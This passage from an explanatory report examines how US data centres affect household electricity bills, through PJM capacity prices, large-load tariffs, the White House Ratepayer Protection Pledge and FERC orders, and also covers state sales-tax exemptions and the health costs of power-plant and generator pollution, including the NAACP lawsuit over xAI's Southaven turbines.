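| Meeks and colleagues | 2010–2024 | US utilities | Prices after data centres arrive | All |
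| Kay and colleagues | 2021–September 2025 | 48 states | The same power plants with and without data centres | Wholesale energy |
| PJM's market monitor | June 2025–May 2029 | PJM | The same capacity offers with and without data centres | Capacity |

The three studies of retail rates end in 2024, and the monitor's $29.4 billion is for delivery years that begin in June 2025 or later, so a household could have gained in the first period and lost in the second. If EPRI is right, data centres were saving a PJM home with a yearly bill of $1,700 roughly $50 to $100 a year by 2024. Based on the monitor's figures for early 2026, the same home would pay an extra $110 or more a year for capacity, enough to cancel the saving.

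Only some regions have capacity markets, so a large increase in PJM has a much smaller effect on the national average. Beer and colleagues report that Berkeley Lab's recent work again linked growing demand to lower prices, except in PJM.

Comparing states can also miss a cost that they share. Delaware, Maryland, New Jersey and Pennsylvania all buy capacity in PJM, and Watten and colleagues place them in the same region. If data centres in Virginia raise the capacity price in all four, a comparison among them won't show the increase. Watten and colleagues tested for effects from neighbouring states and found a small increase that wasn't statistically significant. But the test had little chance of finding a real effect, because the highway plan predicted neighbours' data centres so poorly. In their brief for general readers, they report no evidence of cross-border effects but don't mention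 this weakness.

Construction costs can also arrive late. *Data Center Agglomeration and Power Infrastructure Capacity in the United States* (2026) uses county data from 2010 to 2024 and finds that new power capacity follows a county's first data centre by about three years. Data ending in 2024 would therefore miss much of the capacity added in response to data centres that opened in 2022 or later.

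The studies of retail rates therefore cover a period when the grid had more spare capacity. Latitude Media points out that EPRI's data stop before the hurried construction of 2025 and 2026. Watten and colleagues warn that shortages of gas turbines and transformers, tariffs on solar panels and stalled federal permits could make new supply more expensive than old. The July edition of Berkeley Lab's *Retail Electricity Price Trends and Drivers* (2026) covers prices through 2025, but one more year of data is too little to show the lasting effect.

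### Forecasts

PJM has already set capacity prices until May 2029, and they will stay more than ten times as high as in 2024/25. Across the country, investor-owned utilities asked regulators for a record $18.2 billion in rate increases in 2025, up from $8.2 billion in 2019. Regulators approved 64% of the amount requested between 2021 and 2025. At that rate, the 2025 requests would add $11.6 billion a year, only part of it for data centres. The full amount would come to about 0.3 cents per kilowatt-hour if all American customers shared it equally.

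Kay and colleagues also used their model to forecast wholesale prices up to 2028. They forecast that prices will be about 50% higher than they would be without data centres if companies build everything they have announced and run it at full power all year, and about 20% higher if growth is more moderate. The middle scenarios assume that 40% of the announced new capacity never draws on the grid, because companies cancel it or generate their own power.

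Energy makes up about half of the retail price, so Kay and colleagues assume that retail rates rise by half as much as energy prices in percentage terms. Rates would then rise by about 10% with moderate growth and 25% in the extreme case, which they consider highly improbable. Today's rates already include the effect of existing data centres, so neither figure is a forecast of the rise from today's rates. The estimates leave out the cost of new power lines and any saving from spreading fixed costs. If companies build less wind and solar power than planned, the increases will be larger.

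A forecast for Texas includes both wholesale prices and transmission lines. Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, modelled 371 announced projects with a combined capacity of 38.9 gigawatts by 2030:

| Scenario | Increase for households (cents per kWh) | Yearly cost to a home using 10,500 kWh |
|---|---|---|
| Main case | 1.64 | $172 |
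| Companies can build new gas plants near the data centres | 0.92 | $97 |
| Data centres don't share in paying for transmission | 1.87 | $196 |

Higher wholesale prices cause 68% of the increase in the main case, or about $11 per megawatt-hour. Kay and colleagues estimate that the effect in Texas so far is less than $1. The forecast is probably too high if developers cancel many of the projects, and Texas utilities' lists of potential customers suggest they will. But in this forecast, making data centres pay for their own power lines would leave most of the increase in place.

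## Rules and pledges meant to make data centres pay

State regulators can make a data centre pay for the lines and plants that its own utility builds, but they have little control over prices in a regional wholesale market. Since 2025, American regulators, grid operators and the White House have tried to protect other customers from both construction costs and higher wholesale prices, but the binding rules so far deal mostly with construction costs.

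### How a large-load tariff works

A large-load tariff is a published set of terms for very large electricity customers. Its main purpose is to protect a utility's other customers if a data centre opens late or not at all, or uses less power than its operator requested.

The most important term is a minimum monthly payment. A data centre that reserves 100 megawatts under an 85% minimum pays for at least 85, even in a month when it uses only 40. The minimum applies for years under a long contract, and a customer that leaves early owes an exit fee. The company that signs may be a subsidiary with few assets, so the utility also asks for collateral, such as cash, a bank's letter of credit or a guarantee from the parent company.

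Some tariffs also put data centres in their own customer class. Regulators can then see what data centres cost to serve, instead of averaging that cost with the cost of serving factories. They still have to decide how to divide the cost of shared equipment.

In an earlier example, a utility with 10 terawatt-hours of sales was left with $200 million a year in costs for a data centre that never opened. The table shows how far a minimum payment would protect the other customers, who previously paid 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. It assumes that half of the $200 million is for lines and half for power plants.

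| What the data centre must pay | Average rate for other customers | Extra yearly cost to a home using 10,500 kWh |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.0 cents | $210 |
| 85% of the cost of the lines | 11.2 cents | $121 |
| 85% of the cost of the lines and plants | 10.3 cents | $32 |

The protection lasts only as long as the contract. If the utility recovers the cost of a line evenly over 40 years, 70% of it is still unpaid when a 12-year contract ends.

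### Ohio's tariff

Ohio's utility commission approved a tariff of this kind for AEP Ohio in July 2025. New data centres above 25 megawatts must pay for at least 85% of the capacity they sign up for, whether they use it or not. The obligation lasts 12 years, including up to four years for building up to full power. The owner must also prove it can afford the payments, and must pay an exit fee if it cancels the project.

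The tariff reduced developers' requests to AEP Ohio from about 30 gigawatts of power to about 13. The drop suggests that many of the earlier requests were speculative, since a developer confident of needing the power had less reason to withdraw. Some developers may instead have taken their projects to utilities with easier terms.

The Data Center Coalition and several technology companies opposed the tariff, partly because it singled out data centres instead of covering every large customer.

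AEP Ohio owns lines but no power plants, so the minimum payments cover only the first of these costs. They don't directly lower the capacity price that Ohio's customers pay through PJM, the regional grid operator. They may help indirectly, because when a utility drops speculative projects from its forecast, PJM has less reason to buy capacity for them. The payments go to AEP Ohio, not to the customers of neighbouring utilities who share the cost of regional lines.

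### The Ratepayer Protection Pledge

President Trump announced a national pledge in his State of the Union address in February 2026. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed it at the White House on March 4, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency, or EPA (2026). The text, the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026), contains five promises:

1. Companies will "build, bring, or buy" new power supply for their new demand and pay its full cost.
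2. They will pay for all the new lines and other delivery equipment their data centres require, including upgrades deeper in the network.
3. They will negotiate separate rates with utilities and states, and pay for the power and equipment brought online for them even if they don't use it.
4. They will hire and train local workers.
5. They will work with grid operators to make the grid more reliable and, "whenever possible", make their backup generators available during shortages.

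The first promise covers power plants, which Ohio's tariff doesn't, and the second covers network upgrades whose cost PJM now spreads across several states. If every company kept both promises, other customers would avoid much of the cost of future data centres. But the text sets no date by which new supply must open. A company could open a data centre in 2028, count a gas plant due in 2030 as its new supply, and compete with other customers for existing power until then. The first promise also applies only to new demand, so it doesn't cover the data centres already raising PJM's prices.

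The White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge Proclamation* (2026) says the companies "guarantee" that data centres' energy needs won't increase household electricity costs. The pledge itself is weaker, because it mostly lists actions the companies will take, and prices could still rise even if they took all of them.

Nobody can enforce the pledge as it stands. *Trump expands a voluntary pledge to protect consumers from high utility bills* (Boak and Daly, 2026) describes it as voluntary and nonbinding, and the pledge's text includes no penalties, reporting requirements or outside checks. Its terms become enforceable only when a company accepts them in a contract or a state commission writes them into a tariff.

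Senator Rick Scott introduced a resolution about the pledge on March 25, according to congress.wiki. It would express the opinion of Congress but create no obligation. By July, Congress was also working to put protections into law, as Patel (2026) reports in *White House Expands Data Center Ratepayer Pledge*.

On July 23 the White House announced that 23 governors and at least 187 companies, including 55 utilities and 27 data-centre developers, had joined the pledge. The governors promised to apply its principles "to the greatest extent possible". Only four of them govern states in PJM's region (Indiana, Ohio, Tennessee and West Virginia). The governor of Virginia, which has more data centres than any other state, had not joined.

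The White House also published a list of results, *President Trump’s Ratepayer Protection Pledge Secures American AI Dominance, Protects Consumers* (2026). It includes at least $1.4 billion over 15 years for customers of the Indiana utility NiSource, from deals with Amazon and Google's parent company, and savings of more than $100 a year for a typical household in Georgia. The list gives no calculations, and most of the savings are projections. Some of the deals predate the pledge. NiSource announced its agreement with Amazon in November 2025, and Louisiana's regulator approved the plan to supply Meta's data centre, which is also on the list, in August 2025.

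The list is some evidence that a utility and a large customer can agree on terms that help other customers, but weaker evidence that the pledge caused them to. It also mixes strong protections with weak ones. The White House credits Meta with paying all the costs of connecting its data centre in Louisiana, which are the easiest costs to assign. It credits developers in Wisconsin with covering all the energy and infrastructure costs of their facilities.

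### What AI companies have promised separately

Several companies had made their own promises before they signed. In January 2026 Microsoft said it would ask utilities and regulators to charge it enough to cover the full cost of serving its data centres. OpenAI made a similar promise for Stargate, its programme of large data centres.

Anthropic was not one of the seven original signatories, but in February 2026 it made an unusually specific promise to pay for all the grid upgrades needed to connect its data centres and to help bring new power plants online to match their demand. Until those plants opened, it would work with utilities and outside experts to estimate how much its data centres had raised other customers' prices, and cover the increase. Anthropic has rented most of its computing, but for capacity that it leases in existing data centres, it said only that it was exploring what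 more it could do.

A promise to cover price increases applies to the wholesale market, which tariffs like Ohio's do not address, but the amount owed is hard to calculate. Based on the market monitor's estimates, data centres will add about $4.2 billion to other PJM customers' capacity charges for 2028/29, or roughly $200 million for each gigawatt of data-centre demand. Yet a company with one one-gigawatt site could argue that it owes nothing, because PJM fell so far short of its target in the auction for that year that the price would probably have reached its cap without that site. Each company could make the same argument, although together they caused the increase.

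### PJM's plan to cut new data centres first

On August 13, 2026, PJM asked FERC, the federal energy regulator, to approve a plan to keep new data centres from raising the capacity price. PJM had already told FERC that data-centre demand could grow by 70 gigawatts by 2038, according to Howland. Under PJM's *Interim Resource Adequacy Service Proposal* (2026), a new customer with a peak demand of 50 megawatts or more could either bring its own power supply or connect without one and be among the first to lose power when supplies ran short.

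The plan had several linked parts:

- PJM would keep a register of all large customers, old and new, with their size, location, opening date and backup generators.
- When reserves ran low, PJM would warn utilities, then tell them how much demand to cut. States and utilities would decide which of the new large customers to cut, and those with backup generators could switch to them.
- From the auction for 2029/30, PJM would stop buying capacity for new large customers that hadn't brought their own.

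The third part matters most for bills, because PJM doesn't need to buy capacity for a data centre that it can switch off during a shortage. Chilsen (2026) of the Citizens Utility Board, an Illinois consumer group, called this a "big win for consumers" and noted that PJM's board had initially opposed it. The cuts would have begun in June 2027.

If shortages were rare, the cuts might have cost data centres little, since the chip rent for a few lost hours is a tiny part of the rent for a year.

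Even if FERC had approved the plan, other customers would have faced some costs. New data centres would have raised energy prices in the many hours when power wasn't short, and existing ones would have stayed in the capacity auction. PJM also proposed that data centres could be paid for being cut off, with states deciding which customers would bear the cost. According to Chilsen, PJM said that companies could waive this payment and that the pledge obliged them to.

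FERC rejected most of PJM's plan on October 9, including the service for customers without their own power supply and the rules for customers that brought their own. Howland (2026), in *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*, gives two reasons. The provisions for cutting off customers intruded on the authority of states, which regulate power sales to final customers, including most data centres. They also appeared to be discriminatory, since a new data centre could lose power before an identical one that was already connected.

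FERC kept two small parts of the plan (Marcellus Drilling News, 2026, *Strike Two*). PJM can change how it tracks very large users (Breslin, 2026, *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers*). Tracking could help states decide who should pay, though it doesn't make anyone pay. The US Department of Energy told FERC in October that tracking projects as companies delay, shrink or cancel them "can help assign costs for new generation to the customers responsible" (Howland, 2026, *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*).

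### Federal orders on large customers

FERC has also been working on wider rules. According to JD Supra's *FERC Directs PJM to Facilitate Faster Integration of Large Electric Loads*, it ordered PJM in December 2025 to write new terms for data centres that connect beside power plants, which many developers prefer because ordinary connections take so long. In June 2026 it accepted some of PJM's proposed terms and rejected others (Blank Rome, 2026).

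In October 2025 the Department of Energy asked FERC for a national rule to speed up the connection of large customers, according to the law firm White & Case. On June 18, 2026, FERC instead ordered each of the six regional grid operators it regulates to show that its existing rules were adequate or propose better ones. Sorg and Paullin (2026), in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules*, describe this as stopping short of what the administration wanted. FERC left the national rule open for parts of the country without a regional operator.

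These orders could produce clearer rules for connecting data centres, but Maryland's Office of People's Counsel argues in *OPC asks federal regulators to expand and clarify 'show cause' order* that FERC left in place the PJM rules that "guarantee" households will bear transmission costs caused by data centres. According to RTO Insider, FERC also rejected a request from PJM's market monitor that PJM connect large customers only if it could serve them reliably. That limit would have protected other customers from shortages more directly than any of the measures above, but it could have left data centres waiting years for power.

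The grid operators filed their proposals on November 16, 2026. PJM wants to study requests from large customers and new power plants together in a single year-long review. Howland (2026), in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*, reports that other operators focused on flexible demand, rules for customers that bring their own capacity, and more openness about costs. Faster reviews could ease the shortage if they help new plants open sooner, but they don't determine who pays for the lines.

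### Ireland's connection rules

Ireland has adopted a rule similar to the one FERC blocked. Data centres used 22% of the country's metered electricity in 2024, up from 5% in 2015, and for several years the grid operator effectively stopped accepting new ones around Dublin. In December 2025 the national regulator, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities, set terms for new connections. A large new data centre must provide generators or batteries, on site or nearby, that can match its full demand and supply the wholesale market. It must also meet 80% of its yearly demand with electricity from new Irish renewable projects, and has six years to reach that level.

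In Ireland one regulator oversees the network and the connection of customers, so there is no equivalent of the dispute between FERC and the states. The rule is also stricter than PJM's plan, because a data centre can't avoid the obligation by agreeing to be cut off first. The rule should limit the need for other customers to pay for new power plants, but it doesn't settle how to divide the cost of the network, and gas-fired generators at data centres may increase demand for gas.

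Regulators can deliberately shift costs between customers. From 2010, Irish network charges included an adjustment that moved roughly €50 million a year in costs from large energy users to households. The adjustment was meant to help large employers, and the regulator ended it in 2022. Requiring data centres to bring their own supply would not have prevented such a transfer.

### Can anyone calculate a fair share?

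All these measures assume that someone can work out what a data centre should pay. Theodore Kury, who studies energy regulation at the University of Florida, doubts this in *It may be almost impossible to make data centers pay* (2026). He accepts that a data centre should pay for a line that only it uses, but expects all customers to share the cost of enlarging a substation or finding more electricity.

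He then describes a loophole in dividing costs by peak demand. A data centre that can predict the peak may cut its use briefly and avoid those charges, as cryptocurrency miners in Texas have done. The table extends the earlier example of a data centre that adds $300 million a year to the costs of a utility whose other customers had paid 10 cents per kilowatt-hour:

| How the regulator sets the data centre's share | It pays | Average rate for others |
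|---|---|---|
| Share of peak demand, if it switches off at the peak | $0 | 13.0 cents |
| Share of peak demand, if it runs steadily | $125 million | 11.8 cents |
| Share of energy used | $217 million | 10.8 cents |
| All the costs it added | $300 million | 10.0 cents |

The result in the first row can be fair if the utility knows in advance that the data centre will switch off at the peak, because it can then build less and the $300 million should shrink. The loophole is unfair when the utility has already built for full demand, or when the data centre's use at other times also adds to costs. A minimum payment based on reserved capacity largely closes it, because the data centre owes the money however much it uses in the busiest hour.

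Kury's third concern is who argues for households. Data-centre companies can hire experts to propose a method that suits them. Nearly every state has a consumer advocate, but many of these offices must represent all customers and can't argue for moving costs from one group to another. Maryland's office is one exception, as its argument about transmission costs shows. Small utilities run by cities or rural cooperatives may have even less help, because many have no full-time rate-setting specialists.

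Consumer groups accept that the calculation is difficult but want regulators to put more of the risk on data centres. Consumer Reports' *Data Centers and Energy Affordability* calls for large new users to pay the full cost of the power plants, lines and reliability measures they need, and for utilities and large customers to bear the loss if a project fails. It also calls for utilities to publish their agreements with data centres, which would let outsiders check claims of savings like those on the White House's list.

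Mike Jacobs, an analyst at the Union of Concerned Scientists, argues in *Will Electric Companies Protect Consumer Bills From Data Centers?* (2026) that some large costs are easy to assign, such as billions of dollars of planned transmission equipment whose only purpose is to connect data centres. He calls the protections adopted so far "half-measures". He also writes that meeting new demand adds as much as $9 billion a year to "everyone's" bills in PJM. The monitor's figure for 2028/29 is lower, at $6.3 billion, and data centres will pay part of either sum themselves.

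The industry says publicly that data centres should cover their own costs. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce backed the White House pledge in *U.S. Chamber Supports White House Ratepayer Protection Pledge for Data Centers* (2026), and the Data Center Coalition points to a review it commissioned from E3, which found no evidence of past subsidies. The disagreement is largely about whether those costs include the increase in other customers' prices caused by data centres' demand. Consumer advocates include that increase, but no American tariff or federal order described here requires data centres to refund it.

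## Costs that fall on taxpayers and neighbours

Many American data centres pay no sales tax on their most expensive equipment, and the power plants and generators that supply them pollute the air. State accounts record the lost tax, at least roughly, but the harm to health from this pollution is estimated with computer models, so adding the two figures makes little sense.

### How the tax breaks work

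Around 38 to 40 states exempt data centres from sales tax on equipment such as servers and cooling systems, according to *Data Centers To Lose Out on Tax Breaks* (Robinson, 2026). In Virginia, an operator qualifies by signing an agreement with the state's development agency that sets a minimum investment and number of new jobs. The exemption covers servers, network equipment, chillers and backup generators, but not general building work.

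The sales tax exemption applies again each time the operator replaces its equipment. Suppose a company fills a new data centre with $1 billion of servers in a state with a 6% sales tax, saving $60 million. If it replaces the servers every five years at the same price, it makes four purchases in 20 years and saves $240 million. If better chips lead it to replace them every three years, it makes seven purchases and saves $420 million.

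Washington State no longer exempts replacement servers in data centres from tax, a change the governor's office expects to raise $60 million a year. Governor Bob Ferguson now wants to end the rest of the exemption, which covers equipment and installation work for new data centres. That would raise about $25 million a year and would need the legislature's approval.

Local governments tax land and buildings, and in some states the computers inside them. They can attract a data centre by waiving part of this tax for some years or by taxing its equipment at a lower rate. If a county taxes $1 billion of new servers at 1% instead of 4%, it collects $10 million in the first year instead of $40 million. The taxable value falls as the servers age and rises again when the operator replaces them. Frequent replacement therefore brings more revenue to a county that taxes equipment, but it costs the state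 more in waived sales tax.

### What states give up and what they receive

| State | Revenue given up | Status of the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia | $1.94 billion in fiscal 2025, including local sales tax | Kept in 2026 |
| Texas | More than $1 billion a year | In force |
| Pennsylvania | Close to $2 billion in total by 2031 | In force after a repeal failed in 2026 |
| Washington | About $25 million a year still in place | Ended for replacement servers |

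The Virginia figure, which is 50% higher than the year before, comes from the Virginia Department of Taxation's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026). The data centres that reported to the state employed 9,395 people in fiscal 2025, so the exemption was worth about $207,000 per job. The state's development agency estimates that these data centres supported another 22,107 jobs elsewhere in the economy. Including those jobs would lower the figure to about $62,000 per job. Both ratios would fall if companies bought less equipment. The operators supplied the figures for jobs and tax savings, and the state did not check them independently.

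The agency also estimates that the investments and jobs reported for fiscal 2025 will generate $3.07 billion in other taxes over five years, about two-thirds of it for local governments. The Commonwealth Institute, a Virginia advocacy group, objects that some localities benefit greatly while the state gives up money it could spend anywhere. It notes that the state's legislative auditor, the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC), found that five companies received 82% of the benefit in 2023.

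Virginia's Senate proposed ending the state's tax exemption for data centres from 2027. Taylor (2026) reports in *Virginia Approves First Data Center Power Tax but Keeps Billion-Dollar Incentive* that lawmakers instead kept the exemption and approved the first statewide tax on data centres' electricity use.

Texas will soon have the country's most expensive sales tax exemption for data centres, according to *Texas losing a billion dollars a year on data center tax break* (Cobler and Mahajan, 2026). *Texas’ multibillion-dollar sales tax exemption for data centers is growing* (Cobler, 2026) reports that the state had audited only 20 of the 138 data centres that qualified and found six of those 20 out of compliance. In June 2026, both chambers of Pennsylvania's legislature passed language to repeal that state's exemption, but it never reached the governor, according to *Pennsylvania is on track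 to forgo close to $2 billion by 2031* (Direct Message News, 2026). Since 2021, Pennsylvania has waived the tax at purchase instead of refunding it, and it doesn't track how much each company saves.

### Would the data centres have come anyway?

JLARC estimated in 2024 that each dollar of sales tax Virginia waived for data centres generated about 48 cents in additional state revenue, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). The state would have collected the full dollar only if the data centres had come without the exemption, so the other 52 cents isn't necessarily a loss.

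In 2019 Virginia's legislative audit commission, JLARC, estimated that 90% of the data centre investment would not have come to the state without the tax exemption, and a more recent analysis put the share as high as 100%. The Department of Taxation uses the 90% figure to calculate that the exemption will leave the state and its localities almost $1.3 billion better off from two years of investment. But it counts the full $3.23 billion of waived tax as a cost, even though its own assumption implies that Virginia would not have collected 90% of that money without the exemption.

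The table corrects for this. With the exemption, the state and its localities collect an estimated $5.35 billion in other taxes over the period. Without it, they would collect both the other taxes and the sales tax, but only from the data centres that still came:

| Share of investment that would have come anyway | Revenue without the exemption | Effect of the exemption on revenue |
|---|---|---|
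| 10% | $0.9 billion | +$4.5 billion |
| 40% | $3.4 billion | +$1.9 billion |
| 62% | $5.3 billion | About zero |
| 90% | $7.7 billion | −$2.4 billion |

The break-even share for the state budget alone is lower, roughly 35 to 40%, because localities receive most of the other taxes. The calculation also leaves out the cost of public services and any taxes the same land and workers would otherwise have produced.

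JLARC's 90% figure therefore matters most, and it may now be too high. JLARC based it on competition between states, so it assumes that Virginia alone ends its exemption. If every state ended its exemption at once, companies would still have to build somewhere. They might build somewhat less, since *Torrent of states repeal data center tax exemptions* (Collins, 2026) reports that repeals could raise project costs by 7% or more. But the states as a group are probably giving up a good deal of money to attract data centres from one another.

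Access to electricity may also matter more than it did in 2019. A 6% sales tax on the $400,000 server in the earlier example, which rents for about $210,000 a year, is $24,000, or roughly six weeks' rent. A company that could connect to the grid several months sooner in a state without an exemption might well choose that state.

### How pollution becomes a health cost

Coal and gas plants and diesel generators release fine particles, known as PM2.5, and gases that form more particles in the air. These particles contribute to heart disease, asthma and early death. The main study of data centres' share of the harm is by Han, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Health-Informed Computing*, a team that overlaps with the one behind the water study *Small Bottle, Big Pipe*. The calculation has four steps:

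1. Estimate what share of each region's electricity goes to data centres, and assign them the same share of the pollution from its power plants. Add the pollution from backup generators.
2. Use COBRA, a simplified model from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), to estimate how much this pollution raises particle levels in each county.
3. Convert the increase into extra deaths and illnesses, using formulas from studies of large populations.
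4. Put a monetary value on each death and illness, and add them up.

For deaths, the third step works roughly like this:

extra deaths = yearly deaths × (1 − e^(−β × increase in PM2.5))

β measures how strongly the death rate responds to each extra microgram of particles per cubic metre of air. COBRA uses a low value of 0.0064 and a high value of 0.0113. In a county with 10,000 deaths a year, an increase of 0.01 micrograms per cubic metre would cause 0.6 to 1.1 extra deaths a year.

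Economists value these deaths by what people will pay for a small reduction in risk. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a one-in-100,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. At that value, the cost to the county is $6 million to $11 million a year. Nobody receives a bill for this cost, and individual deaths cannot be traced to the pollution.

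The national results, with COBRA's low and high estimates in brackets, are:

| | 2023 | 2028, low growth | 2028, high growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity used (TWh) | 176 | 325 | 580 |
| Deaths | 433 | 705 | 1,262 |
| Health cost (billion dollars) | 6.7 (5.0–8.3) | 11.7 (8.9–14.4) | 20.9 (16.0–25.9) |
| Health cost per kWh | 3.8 cents | 3.6 cents | 3.6 cents |

The median prompt to Google's Gemini causes about a thousandth of a cent in health costs, at a rate of 3.8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Data centres caused about 1.3% of the estimated health cost of all fuel burned in American power plants, factories and buildings in 2023.

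The average cost was $47 per household, but in the worst-affected county it was about seven times as high. Several of the worst-affected counties are in West Virginia, where coal plants supply data centres in Virginia. People there breathe the pollution, while most of the tax revenue goes to Virginia.

### How reliable are the estimates?

The cost per kilowatt-hour barely changes between 2023 and 2028, so nearly all of the projected increase comes from higher electricity use. The model's 2028 power supply reflects federal and state rules as of May 2018, and Han and colleagues warn that later changes could substantially affect the results. They also assume that data centres use the region's average mix of power. The true cost is higher than this estimate if a utility keeps a coal plant open for a new data centre, and lower if the data centre leads someone to build a wind farm.

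The national estimate also leaves out gas plants at data centres, which Han and colleagues describe as still limited. That may soon change, because developers are planning or building more than 90 gigawatts of these plants, according to EESI, an environmental policy group.

*Measuring the Impact of Data Centers in the United States Economy* (Muller, 2026) estimates that data centres' electricity use caused $24.6 billion of damage in 2025, with a range of about $10 billion to $33 billion. This is much higher than the earlier estimate, but the two aren't directly comparable because 80% of the newer figure is damage from greenhouse gases, which falls on people around the world and in future generations. Air pollution accounts for only about $5 billion, or 2 cents per kilowatt-hour.

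Muller's air-pollution cost per kilowatt-hour is roughly half of Han and colleagues'. Muller uses power-plant data from 2025 for several of the main pollutants and counts only deaths, while Han and colleagues also count illness. The choice of health formula matters at least as much. Assuming a stronger link between particles and deaths raises Muller's total by $6.1 billion, which would bring the air-pollution cost to about 4.4 cents per kilowatt-hour. Muller also calculates that if AI raised American economic output by 0.5%, the damage from AI's energy use would be about 2.4% of the gain, though the people who gain aren't necessarily the ones who breathe the pollution.

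Estimates for a single site are more disputed. The Piedmont Environmental Council, a Virginia conservation group, commissioned a study of a data centre in Loudoun County that gets its main power from eight gas turbines on site. The study used COBRA and assumed the site emitted as much as its permit allows. In reply, the Virginia Department of Environmental Quality's *Stationary Source Assessment (SSA) Response to Health Impact Claims* (2026) calculated that actual emissions in 2025 were 69% of the permitted limit for fine particles and 47% for nitrogen oxides. Using those figures would lower the estimated harm by perhaps a third to a half.

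The regulator also objected to the simplified model that the study used to trace the pollution. In another case, that model had predicted particle levels at least five times as high as the regulator's preferred method did, though the two could be compared at only one location. This is a serious criticism of the single-site result, but it applies less directly to the national study, which used a different simplified model and warns against using its results to judge individual projects.

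Some of the regulator's other arguments are weaker. It noted that particle levels near the site fell after the turbines started in 2024, but it also blamed Canadian wildfires for the high levels in 2023. It stressed that the area meets federal air standards. The Piedmont Environmental Council (2026) replied that the regulator had asked "a compliance question" instead of a health question. The EPA treats fine particles as harmful even below its own limits.

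### Backup generators

Diesel generators account for only 8% of Han and colleagues' national estimate for 2023, because operators normally run them only for tests and maintenance, often 10 to 20 hours a year. Han and colleagues assume that the generators emit 10% of what their permits allow. In Virginia, they emitted about 7% in 2023. If all the state's data-centre generators emitted their full yearly allowance, for example during a long blackout, the health cost would rise from $220–300 million a year to $2.2–3.0 billion.

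Some plans to protect electricity customers could increase this pollution. Through its pledge, the White House asks companies to make backup generators available during power shortages, and PJM wanted new data centres to switch to theirs when electricity supplies ran low. The EPA has said that, under certain conditions, data centres may run backup generators for up to 50 hours a year to support the grid, several times as long as they usually run for maintenance. Virginia now requires cleaner diesel generators at data centres that apply for air permits after July 1, 2026, according to Axios' *New reports raise pollution questions about Virginia data centers* (2026).

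### The turbines in Southaven, Mississippi

xAI powers its Colossus 2 data centre, in the Memphis area, partly with gas turbines across the state line in Southaven. In April 2026 the civil-rights organisation NAACP sued the company under the Clean Air Act, which lets private groups enforce some pollution rules. It alleges that xAI and a subsidiary installed and ran 27 turbines there between August and December 2025 without an air permit. Earthjustice, which represents the NAACP, says the site is half a mile from homes and a mile from an elementary school. Court filings put the number of turbines at 57 by mid-May, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's xAI Gets Trump DOJ Backing*.

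The original 27 turbines could emit more than 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. The Loudoun County site, which has eight turbines with pollution controls and 42 diesel generators, may emit no more than 95 tons. The turbines may differ in size, but the gap suggests that permits and pollution controls can matter a lot to neighbours. The NAACP has asked the court to make xAI install the best available controls and pay penalties. In May it also asked the court to order the turbines stopped until the company had permits.

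Mississippi's environmental regulator had said that the turbines needed no permit because they were "mobile" and would stay for less than a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Launches Clean Air Lawsuit Over xAI 'Colossus' Data Center*. In October, Judge Debra Brown let the US Justice Department join the NAACP's case against xAI but rejected the department's claim that it had the power to end the case, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026). The department then filed a claim against the NAACP, asking the court to declare that the department could end the suit (Moltzen, 2026, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*).

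On October 30 the judge also refused xAI's request to dismiss the case. She ruled that the turbines are not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air-quality plan and that the NAACP has the right to sue, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026). She did not decide whether xAI broke the law.
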